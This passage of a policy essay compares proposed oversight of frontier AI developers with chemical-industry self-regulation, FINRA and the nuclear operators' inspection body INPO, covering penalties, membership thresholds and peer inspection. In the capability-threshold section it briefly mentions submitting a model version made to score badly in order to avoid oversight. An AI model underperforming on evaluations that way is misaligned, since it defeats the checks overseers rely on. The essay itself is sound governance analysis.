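Subtracting an expected loss from both developers' first set of payoffs whenever either of them races shows how large the shared loss would have to be to change the game. If the loss is 1, a lone racer still gets 4, which is more than the 3 it would get by being careful. The loss must exceed 2 to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Managers will also discount a disaster by its probability. If a disaster would reduce each developer's payoff by 100, but racing makes it only one percentage point more likely, it counts as a loss of 1. The racer would also suffer from its own accident whether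 or not the others did. Shared fate therefore does less to restrain the reckless developer than to give the careful one a reason to pay for inspections.

Events in 2026 give the argument some support. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Axios reports that fears about cyberattacks prompted both interventions, so alarm over one company's models may have made officials quicker to control another's. But GPT-5.6 may have worried officials regardless of Anthropic's models, and neither intervention followed a disaster. The restrictions also applied to particular models, so competitors could still sell theirs. Likewise, the class action over the Hugging Face incident is against OpenAI, not the industry.

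Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that collaboration would make laboratories interdependent, with each invested in the others' commitment to safety. That is plausible, but if interdependence is partly a result of cooperation, it can't fully explain why rivals would start cooperating. An ordinary incident at one developer seems more likely to help its rivals' sales than to hurt them. A catastrophe would probably bring restrictions on every developer, but by then it would be too late for peer supervision to prevent it.

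### Inside knowledge and the pace of change

Reviewers from a rival developer have general skill in training and testing models, but they have inside knowledge only of their own company. They still need the other developer to disclose its data, methods and results. A law could require the same disclosure to a public agency.

The skill is harder to replace, and much of the difficulty is money. FINRA spends $1.3 billion a year, nearly as much as the SEC, and is funded by industry fees. Congress could let a public agency charge fees too, and exempt it from the usual government pay scales. ARI would have the government provide independent checks at first, then gradually hand the work to approved private assessors as that market develops. Hassabis proposes the opposite order, with industry starting and government compulsion coming later. ARI would also draw on developers' expertise when writing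 the rules, but would not let those who might benefit from weak oversight make the final decision.

On speed, Thomas argues that a framework written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and Amodei worried in June that early policy measures were at least a year behind the technology. Private rules can change faster than any legislature works. Anthropic revised its policy three times between October 2024 and May 2025, rewrote it the following February, and had reached version 3.4 by July. But the February rewrite removed the commitment to pause, and developers who can tighten a rule quickly can also loosen it quickly.

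A statute doesn't need to contain the technical rules. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law can also set up the systems that generate rules. Her examples are registration of frontier models, registration and identification of autonomous AI agents, and the regulatory markets described earlier. Congress could also give an agency authority to update tests. Supporters of an SRO reply that an ordinary agency would still be too slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes this argument, and notes that the newspaper had published an essay a year earlier calling to abolish FINRA and similar bodies. The Cato Institute (2026) agrees that a private body could update its methods nearly as fast as models develop, but warns that the history of securities regulation shows how the division between private experts and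 public overseers can break down.

Any supervisor, including a committee of rival developers, would face some of the delay because it would have to wait for experimental results. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models gave real help with biology. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

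### Harm that nobody can repair

Ordinary liability law makes a company pay after it has caused harm. This deters poorly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. If a developer worth $500 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million, because bankruptcy caps what it pays. It would have reason to spend only a tenth of what prevention is worth. Some scholars propose heavy damages for near misses, which a company could still pay. Thomas objects that legislators or courts would first have to define a near miss and then keep the definition current.

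The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to check models before release, and also during training, given where the 2026 incidents happened. It doesn't settle who should check them. The supervisor must be able to stop a release, and the US government showed in June that it could do so without an industry body. The same risk weighs against a long voluntary trial period, because the first serious failure might do irreversible harm.

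### The case for regulating developers directly

To supervise rival developers, a body needs usable tests, access to unreleased models, and staff who understand the results. A public agency with those things could supervise the developers itself, without giving them seats on a board. ARI wants standards to be mandatory, enforceable and ultimately set by government. Amodei, who heads a leading laboratory, also has doubts about private control. He said in a 2025 interview that no one had elected him and Sam Altman, and that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making such decisions (Fortune, 2025).

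Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued for public authority in articles for the Brookings Institution, including *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026), published in September. In October he objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the Joint Commitment leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His earlier work starts from the same race that Thomas describes. In a 2024 Brookings article, he argued that without enforceable, uniform standards some companies would cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences. As a guest on *Lawfare Daily* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), he conceded that existing agencies lack the necessary culture, structure and personnel and, like Thomas, suggested creating a new one.

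In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (2026), Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute accepts that self-regulatory organizations could be a piece of AI regulation "but never the entire thing", and warns against locking in a few incumbents. His objection to relying on self-regulation alone applies most strongly to SAFA and the Joint Commitment, which have no public authority above them.

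Opponents also suspect that self-regulation delays legislation. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argues that technology companies know regulation is probably inevitable and support limited measures to prevent bolder reform. A voluntary scheme could have this effect even if its founders wanted a law, because busy legislators may drop a problem that seems to be handled already. The danger is greater if the scheme comes with federal preemption of state law. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier AI, and replacing them with a weak federal arrangement would leave less binding law than before. ARI would allow only narrow preemption, and only once a strong federal framework exists.

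Each of the three leading companies has published a blueprint for federal legislation, so the developers' public positions don't suggest simple obstruction. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want a single body that could restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. But these public positions are weaker evidence of whether the companies obstruct regulation than their lobbying when a particular bill comes up for a vote.

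The usual reply is that waiting for Congress means having no federal rules. In July, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) called for swift legislation, and Thomas cites a finding that 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. But Congress was at an impasse at the end of September. CEPA, a policy institute, has argued that Republican opposition and industry lobbying would block strict federal rules, but that a self-regulatory model could be politically acceptable.

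Another concern about direct regulation, even if it could pass, is that the White House might control the regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers an independent standards board to such a regulator. The administration's restrictions of summer 2026, imposed with few published rules, give that concern some support. But the same White House could also control the agency supervising an SRO, so adding an industry body wouldn't remove the problem.

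The stalemate in Congress helps the case for voluntary supervision much more than the case for Thomas's SRO, which would need a statute, as a new regulator would. A voluntary body can start now, but it lacks the penalties needed to secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Until Congress acts, it could still do work that developers will join if they are confident others will too, such as developing shared tests, circulating incident reports and spreading the cheaper safeguards. Legislators would have little reason to give up state laws in exchange for this work.

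## Making membership and rules binding: chemicals and stockbroking

A voluntary body can spread safeguards only among companies that join it and keep their commitments. Many American chemical companies have belonged to such a body since 1989. Because the government collects pollution reports from individual plants, researchers can compare members' pollution with that of other companies. American stockbrokers must belong to their industry's body, FINRA, which can fine them or put them out of business.

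### Who joins a voluntary program

A safety program that doesn't check its members may attract companies with bad records, because they gain most from looking respectable. Economists call this adverse selection. In an invented example, membership is worth $10 million a year to a clean company and $30 million to a dirty one, because the dirty one has more lawsuits and protests to fear. Following the rules costs the clean company $5 million and the dirty one $40 million. If the program enforces its rules, the clean company joins and the dirty one stays out. If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, ignore the rules and keep the full $30 million. Once outsiders notice that the rules aren't enforced, membership is worth less to every member.

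A second problem is moral hazard. A company may join in good faith and then let its standards slip, because membership protects it from criticism.

The chemical industry's program, Responsible Care, was open to both problems. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, started it after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the first large study of the program, reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. People who didn't live within a few miles of a plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such programs across several industries, observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only where the public thinks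 an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted.

The association required all its members, about 180 companies, to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes didn't set targets, so a company could satisfy the pollution code by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each year members graded their own progress and their chief executives signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

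King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies and to work in dirtier parts of the industry. They also polluted more than expected.

This pattern fits adverse selection, but it doesn't establish that companies joined to hide their records. The association imposed the program on its existing members, many of whom had presumably joined for its lobbying before the program existed. King and Lenox found little sign that later entrants were dirtier than those already inside, or that clean companies were leaving.

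*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) gives more direct evidence about enforcement. It describes a study by Lenox and Nash of four trade association programs, using data on more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. The more polluting companies tended to join at least one of the programs, and the cleaner ones tended to join another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, unlike the less successful ones. Four programs are too few to establish that expulsions made the difference, and Lenox offers the explanation as speculation, but it is the result we would expect from the invented example above.

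### What Responsible Care achieved

Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half during the decade King and Lenox studied, so members could point to progress. But compared with similar plants, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. When the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With that method, only companies that joined or left during the period provide evidence about the program's effect, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the program had not helped than that it had done harm. They also acknowledged that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

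Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the program's effect from differences between companies that join and those that don't. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods was to look for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company, and its Louisiana plant joins too even though nothing has changed there. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the program. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of progress.

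Neither the study nor its earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found that membership reduced pollution on average, but the exact figure is less certain. The earlier version used a smaller sample and found no average change in pollution per employee, though some calculations gave increases of 7 to 9 percent. The method also assumes that lessons a company learns in New Jersey don't make it much cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. The researchers tested this assumption statistically, but it is a strong one to make about a company with a central engineering staff.

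The record on accidents is better. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, cite research that found members' plants had fewer accidents between 1988 and 2001, by 0.66 to 2.99 per 100 plants a year depending on the statistical method. But their own analysis found no significant reduction between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that only the early members benefited, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

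One reason for the contrast may be that an explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. AI safeguards also differ in whom they protect. Every developer already wants to stop thieves from copying its models, so a voluntary body that shares good security methods is helping its members do what they want. Stopping a model from helping someone build a biological weapon mostly protects other people. A body without penalties will probably have more trouble getting members to pay for that, especially if it means delaying a release.

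### Adding peer review and outside certification

Responsible Care later tried both remedies that AI developers are now discussing. From 1996, people from other chemical companies reviewed each member's management process at its headquarters and plants. Li and colleagues point out that these reviews were not audits and did not identify violations of regulations.

An advocacy organization, the Public Interest Research Group, had already tested the members' openness. In 1992 it called 192 plants with nine questions about their policies, which the program required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, about a tenth of all the plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information. Li and colleagues conclude that peer review was not working as expected. If the two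 figures are comparable, the share of plants providing the information had more than doubled, but three-quarters still did not provide it.

In 2002 the association approved a tougher rule that required every member, from 2005, to obtain certification from an independent organization and renew it every three years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared how emissions changed at members' and non-members' plants after the rule took effect. An earlier draft had reported that certification reduced emissions, but the published paper, which covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants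 and also found no significant effect.

These results don't rule out a small improvement. Members knew by 2002 that certification was coming, and any early cleanup would make the later change look smaller. But the certifiers checked management practices, and a company can have well-documented procedures without reducing its emissions.

King has taken a more favorable view of the reforms. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credited his work with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also argues that effective programs need impartial checks and an outside threat, from government or campaigning organizations, to discipline their members. Responsible Care had such checks by 2005, but the later studies suggest that they were not enough, at least when they covered management rather than results.

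The external audits in the Joint Commitment, and those by the auditors that SAFA plans to certify, could have the same problem. An auditor could confirm that a developer has a testing procedure, a responsible manager and a record of meetings, and still not know whether the model will help someone make a pathogen. Thomas favors requirements about process, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that auditors should also repeat some of the developer's tests.

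Lenox's main remedy for members that don't comply is expulsion, but a voluntary body can't use it freely because some members are too important to lose. Lenox thinks Responsible Care would probably have ended if leading companies such as Dow and DuPont had left. A member can also avoid any lesser penalty by leaving.

### How FINRA binds its members

Making membership compulsory by law deals with adverse selection, because a bad company can't use membership to look better than its rivals or leave when the body penalizes it. Moral hazard remains, so the body still has to inspect its members and punish those that break the rules.

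Membership of a brokers' association became compulsory for American stockbrokers in stages. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC, write rules and discipline their members. Members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, which made staying out expensive but still possible. The non-members in Braithwaite's figures, whom the SEC inspected so rarely, had chosen not to join. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the main brokers' association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms.

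Thomas explains that every brokerage firm, and every registered representative working for one, must now belong to FINRA to trade securities, so its rules govern at least one side of almost every securities trade in the country. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Companies that want to sell shares to the public, by contrast, can choose among stock exchanges with different rules.

The SEC controls the makeup of FINRA's board and must approve FINRA's rules, which cover matters such as how brokers treat customers, supervise employees, keep records and prevent money laundering. FINRA's staff monitor and examine the firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can then fine a firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

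Critics complain that FINRA is not open enough and has a conflict of interest because it decides how to spend the fines it collects. An AI body with the same arrangement might pursue violations that are easy to prove and carry large fines ahead of those that are most dangerous. Congress could avoid this by sending the fines to the Treasury. People FINRA investigates also lack the protection against self-incrimination that they would have in a criminal case. Thomas suggests that a new law could provide it. For AI, this protection could make safety failures harder to investigate, since an engineer who declined to answer might be the only person who knew why a safeguard had failed.

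### What FINRA missed

The frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford came to light within a few months of each other in 2008 and 2009. Madoff had been paying his investors with other investors' money for many years, and Stanford had sold billions of dollars of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua by making false claims about its investments. Both men controlled brokerage firms that belonged to FINRA.

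In 2009 a committee appointed by FINRA's board reported on what had gone wrong. At least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings about Stanford's certificates between 2003 and 2005, but staff were unsure whether the certificates were securities, and so whether FINRA had authority to act. Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no power to regulate, although FINRA's examiners came across facts that they should have questioned further.

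Thomas argues that a fraudster like Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers, but much less easily among a dozen AI developers. That is probably true of many frauds, but Madoff was one of the best-known people in his industry and had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market. Having fewer members would not have given FINRA authority over his advisory business. An AI oversight body would have a similar gap if it could examine models only when developers released them. A company could then run a much more capable model internally for months without review, and several of the incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing.

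The SEC, the public backstop, also failed to uncover Madoff's fraud in its own investigations, although it had authority over investment advisers and had received several detailed complaints about him. FINRA later created an office for whistleblowers. That would help when an organization misses a warning because it reaches the wrong person, but not when officials believe the matter is outside their powers. A law on frontier AI should therefore specify who must act on a warning when the industry body and the agency each think it is the other's responsibility.

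Misconduct persists among brokers and advisers even in a compulsory system. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied FINRA's public records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the offenders lost their jobs, but other firms, often with poor records themselves, hired many of them. This suggests that leaving discipline to employers is not enough if a competitor will hire the offender. The figures don't show how much misconduct FINRA prevented, since nobody can observe the same advisers without it.

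### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about profit will break a rule if the gain, *G*, is larger than the fine, *F*, multiplied by the chance of being caught, *p*. The fine therefore deters the company only when *F* > *G*/*p*.

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model three months early, before finishing the required tests, and the industry body catches 40 percent of such violations. To deter this, the fine must exceed $5 billion ($2 billion divided by 0.4). A $2 billion fine might look severe and would take away the whole gain whenever the developer was caught, but the developer would still be $1.2 billion better off on average for breaking the rule.

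Better inspection reduces the fine needed. If the body caught 80 percent of violations, a fine just above $2.5 billion would be enough. If it caught only 10 percent, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion. A court might consider that disproportionate, and some developers could not pay it.

FINRA's fines are far smaller than the $5 billion fine in the example. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine up to that time. With a 40 percent chance of detection, that fine would deter only violations worth less than about $23 million. The $5 billion fine is almost 90 times as large, and nearly four times FINRA's annual budget of $1.3 billion. FINRA's fines may suit the violations that most brokers are tempted to commit, but if an AI law copied their scale, developers could expect to profit from releasing early even after accounting for the fine.

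Suspending the model may work better than a fine. If the model kept earning an extra $2 billion every three months, a suspension of about seven and a half months would cost the developer as much as the $5 billion fine. The body doesn't have to estimate the gain in advance, since a suspension costs more for a more profitable model. A suspension also takes effect while there is still something to prevent, whereas a developer could keep selling the model while disputing a large fine for years. The main drawback is that customers who rely on the model lose it too.

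The calculation covers only the developer's incentives and treats a violation that ends in disaster like any other. It also assumes that managers act in the company's interest. A manager who expects to be promoted for launching on time and to have left before any case is decided may ignore even a $5 billion fine.

### Disciplining a dozen members

An AI body would find it easier than FINRA does to monitor its members, but harder to punish them. If FINRA divided its budget evenly, it would spend about $430,000 on each firm. An AI body with 12 members and a budget of only $100 million could spend more than $8 million on each, enough for a permanent team of specialists at every developer.

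But if FINRA bars one of 3,000 brokers, customers still have plenty of others. Expelling one of 12 developers would remove a product used by millions of people, and perhaps by the government agency that has to approve the expulsion. It would also cost the body a twelfth of its income if members paid equal fees, and much more if fees depended on revenue and the developer was large. Thomas recognizes that each member would have unusual political influence, and he recommends strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene.

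A developer expelled from a voluntary body such as SAFA is embarrassed but no longer bound by its rules, while one expelled under a compulsory scheme has to stop operating. Embarrassment may be too weak a penalty for a company that already has a bad reputation, and a shutdown may be too drastic to use against a large one.

A compulsory body for AI would therefore need penalties that leave the company in business. It could suspend a model, or bar a developer from releasing new models while its existing ones stay available. The government's restrictions in June 2026 applied to particular models, which suggests that suspending a model is politically possible even when closing a company is not.

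FINRA's registration of individuals may be the most useful part of its system to copy. An AI law could require the people who approve a model's release to register with the body, which could suspend or bar them for ignoring a failed test. The company could keep serving its customers, but the manager in the earlier example would have a personal reason to wait. Registration would also address the weakness that Egan, Matvos and Seru found among financial advisers, by preventing a barred executive from doing the same job at a competitor. The law would have to define the job carefully, or companies would register junior employees to take the blame.

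### Deciding who has to join

A law that makes membership compulsory must define which companies it covers, and those near the threshold will have a reason to stay just below it. One common test is the amount of computation used to train a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. This test is attractive because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins and record it during training.

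Training compute is becoming a poor guide to what models can do. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. A threshold of 10^26 operations, applied to each model separately, would miss most of the models a leading developer released that year.

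backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the figure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computation. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If they did, a law that covers a company as soon as any one of its models crosses the line would still cover Anthropic, and its rules could then apply to the smaller models too. A company whose models all stayed below the line would escape.

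Lowering the line would help only for a while. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 10^25 in two years. Models below a fixed line would therefore become more capable every year, and a line low enough to cover them might also cover universities and small companies whose models are harmless.

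A capability test measures something closer to the danger. Hassabis would use benchmark scores to decide membership, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation organization METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. A developer that wants to avoid membership could also submit a version made to perform badly, or keep its best model for internal use and never submit it. Someone would also have to test non-members to find out whether the rules apply to them.

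Kaplan's article discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model has learned to predict text in its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that developers use it, along with other measurements, to set common limits on progress. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in ability, so loss is unsuitable as the only test of membership.

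The financial thresholds that Thomas would combine with computation are easier to check, but each leaves out a different kind of company.

| Test | Main advantage | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The developer can estimate it before training starts | Capable models trained efficiently |
| Capability | It measures something close to the danger | Models kept for internal use, or made to score badly |
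| Revenue | Auditors already check it | A well-funded laboratory that has sold nothing yet |
| Research spending | It rises before there is a product to sell | A company that cheaply improves someone else's open model |

Spending could also become less informative if AI systems do more of the research, because a small company with few salaries to pay might then advance quickly. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how much of their AI research AI itself performs and how they divide their computing power among uses. Total computing power would be harder to disguise than the figure for one training run, because splitting a run into parts doesn't reduce the total.

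Each test misses some companies, so a law that covered only companies meeting all of them would miss every company that any one test misses. A two-stage rule would be safer. Any company above a modest level of research spending or computing power, counting its subsidiaries, would have to register and submit its models for testing, including those it uses only internally. The supervising agency would then require it to join if it met any one of several higher thresholds, and could exempt a company that showed its models were well behind the frontier. A company left out by mistake could release a dangerous model that nobody outside the company had examined, which is worse than making a company pay for some unnecessary tests until it obtains an exemption.

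## Inspecting a rival's safety work: how nuclear operators do it

Even with compulsory membership and large fines, an industry body still has to find out which members are dangerous. The chemical industry's peer reviewers examined management processes, and members' pollution did not measurably improve. American nuclear operators inspect one another much more closely. Through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), they send teams into each other's plants for weeks at a time, grade the plants, and reveal the grades at a meeting of rival chief executives.

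### Why the utilities began inspecting one another

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated called for strict government standards and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011), which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

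Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain what followed the Three Mile Island accident. The title refers to the utilities' position afterwards, when each depended on the worst operator among them to avoid another accident. Industry officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "independent barony", so the unity that made INPO possible was largely a result of the accident. AI developers' present rivalry doesn't rule out similar unity, but the nuclear precedent gives little reason to expect it before a serious accident.

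Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since. Its board consists mainly of those companies' chief executives, and it has a council of outside advisers. INPO does not lobby or campaign for nuclear power, because that could make its judgments less credible. It pays salaries that match the industry's, which a government inspectorate usually can't.

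### A plant evaluation from start to finish

*Changing Business as Usual* describes the process as it worked around 2010. An inspection team had about 20 people. A third were INPO's permanent inspectors, a third were utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for a single inspection.

The work took five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, then two weeks on site. Evaluators looked at operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and training, and watched control room crews handle simulated emergencies. They spent another week writing up the results and perhaps one more going through them with INPO's president. *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (USA Communications, 2019) describes a later trial at a Minnesota plant, in which a smaller team went back to the site to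 validate its findings before completing the report.

Each finding comes with a recommendation. An example appears in INPO papers that a Philadelphia Electric executive sent to the government (Austin, 1988). In field notes from a 1985 visit to the company's Peach Bottom plant, evaluators wrote that managers were not involved enough in monitoring and coaching their staff, and recommended that managers observe the work more often. The notes linked this finding to one from 1984, so the company could not treat it as a new problem.

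At an exit meeting, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive and often adds impressions too subjective for the written report. INPO also grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines a 1 as excellent and a 5 as meaning that the margin of safety is substantially reduced. The grades grew out of assessments that INPO first gave chief executives in 1983.

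The plant then sends INPO a list of planned corrections, and the next team checks whether they worked. INPO can arrange for specialists from other plants to help in the meantime. It also shares useful lessons with all its members, after removing the plant's name.

INPO visits each plant about every two years, which would be too seldom for a frontier developer that might replace its best model several times between visits. INPO has partly addressed this problem since 2014 by having staff monitor plants' data continuously, with one person responsible for about six sites. The *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2026, contains INPO's own account of the current system. Members must report the most urgent events within six business days. Full peer reviews, which INPO now conducts under the rules of the World Association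 of Nuclear Operators, still involve 18 to 25 people, but the visits between them can start with a team of four if a plant is doing well.

The system is affordable but needs many people. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or $1.5 million for each of the 66 sites then operating. For 2025, it expected utilities to lend it about 650 people for short assignments, in addition to roughly 375 permanent and loaned staff. A similar body for AI could easily raise the money, but developers would be much less willing to lend it engineers.

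### Where the pressure comes from

Once a year, usually in November, INPO's president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and tells them every site's grade. Around 2010, about 40 percent of sites received a 1, another 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. The head of a utility with a 4 had to explain the result on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, an honor that one former nuclear executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

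Most of the pressure therefore fell on the seven to ten sites with a 3 or 4. The other chief executives had reason to apply it, and could also offer to lend the site experienced staff. If a dozen AI developers were graded in the same proportions, one or two would get a 3 or 4. That would concentrate attention on them, but a grader who had to name one company in front of its competitors might be tempted to give it a 2 instead.

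A poor INPO assessment can cost an operator money as well as embarrass it. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the operators own, covers damage to their plants and the cost of interruptions. NEIL reviews INPO's assessments and charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. It also requires a policyholder that leaves INPO to show how it will get equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left, and *Changing Business as Usual* reports that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover if one did. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but a utility would find it very hard to operate without it.

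INPO can complain to a utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, it had never needed to suspend a member. The NRC is the backstop for these measures. It licenses reactors, inspects them itself and can order them to close. INPO asks members to report their own violations, but if a member doesn't, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

### Peach Bottom

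The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was the hardest test of INPO's willingness to confront a member. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. In testimony the following February, the NRC (1988) called the behavior pervasive and said that supervisors had known about it.

*Changing Business as Usual*, which draws on Rees, treats the case as proof of INPO's power. In its account, INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, an industry panel condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. A January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to the company's directors supports only part of that account.

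Pate's letter, among the papers Austin sent to the NRC, shows that INPO recognized the trouble early. In December 1984 its evaluators found declining performance and weak supervision, and told the chief executive. They returned ahead of schedule in December 1985 and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", sent a special letter when management became defensive, and met the top two executives privately in April 1986. INPO raised the grade to 4 in November 1986.

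Less than five months later, the NRC closed the plant. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a 5 as a grade that triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after receiving one. The immediate cause of the order was a report from six General Electric engineers. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. They told management what they saw, and when nothing changed, they went to the NRC.

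INPO's visiting teams correctly diagnosed a failing organization, but getting the plant closed took people who were there on every shift and could go to the government. This supports Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators at AI developers, provided the evaluators can report to a public agency without the company's permission.

INPO was more forceful after the shutdown. Pate told a committee of the company's directors that any improvements were unlikely to last, and in September 1987 INPO lowered the grade to 5 again. At the exit meeting in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation until Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts. An INPO manager then read seven inches of documents at the company's headquarters, in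 which witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others when licensed operators had rubber band fights.

In his letter, Pate held corporate management responsible and called for major changes. INPO asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the NRC's chairman. When Austin forwarded it to the NRC, he accepted that management was responsible but said the letter raised "no new substantive issues".

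The NRC did not vote to allow a restart until April 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown cost the company about $250 million. At most half a percent of that was its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed. INPO did confront a powerful member, but the company was able to resist for more than two years and had much more reason to listen once it needed the NRC's permission to reopen.

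### Better performance, and who deserves the credit

Nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO began. The table gives INPO's own figures, from its 2007 report and its account in the NRC report. An automatic scram is an emergency shutdown that the plant's safety systems start without an operator.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible output produced | 63 percent | Above 91 percent | Above 93 percent, on a related measure |
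| Automatic scrams per plant each year | Six | None at most plants | Two years of record lows for all scrams, then a rise in late 2023 and early 2024 |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level | Steady, near the record low |

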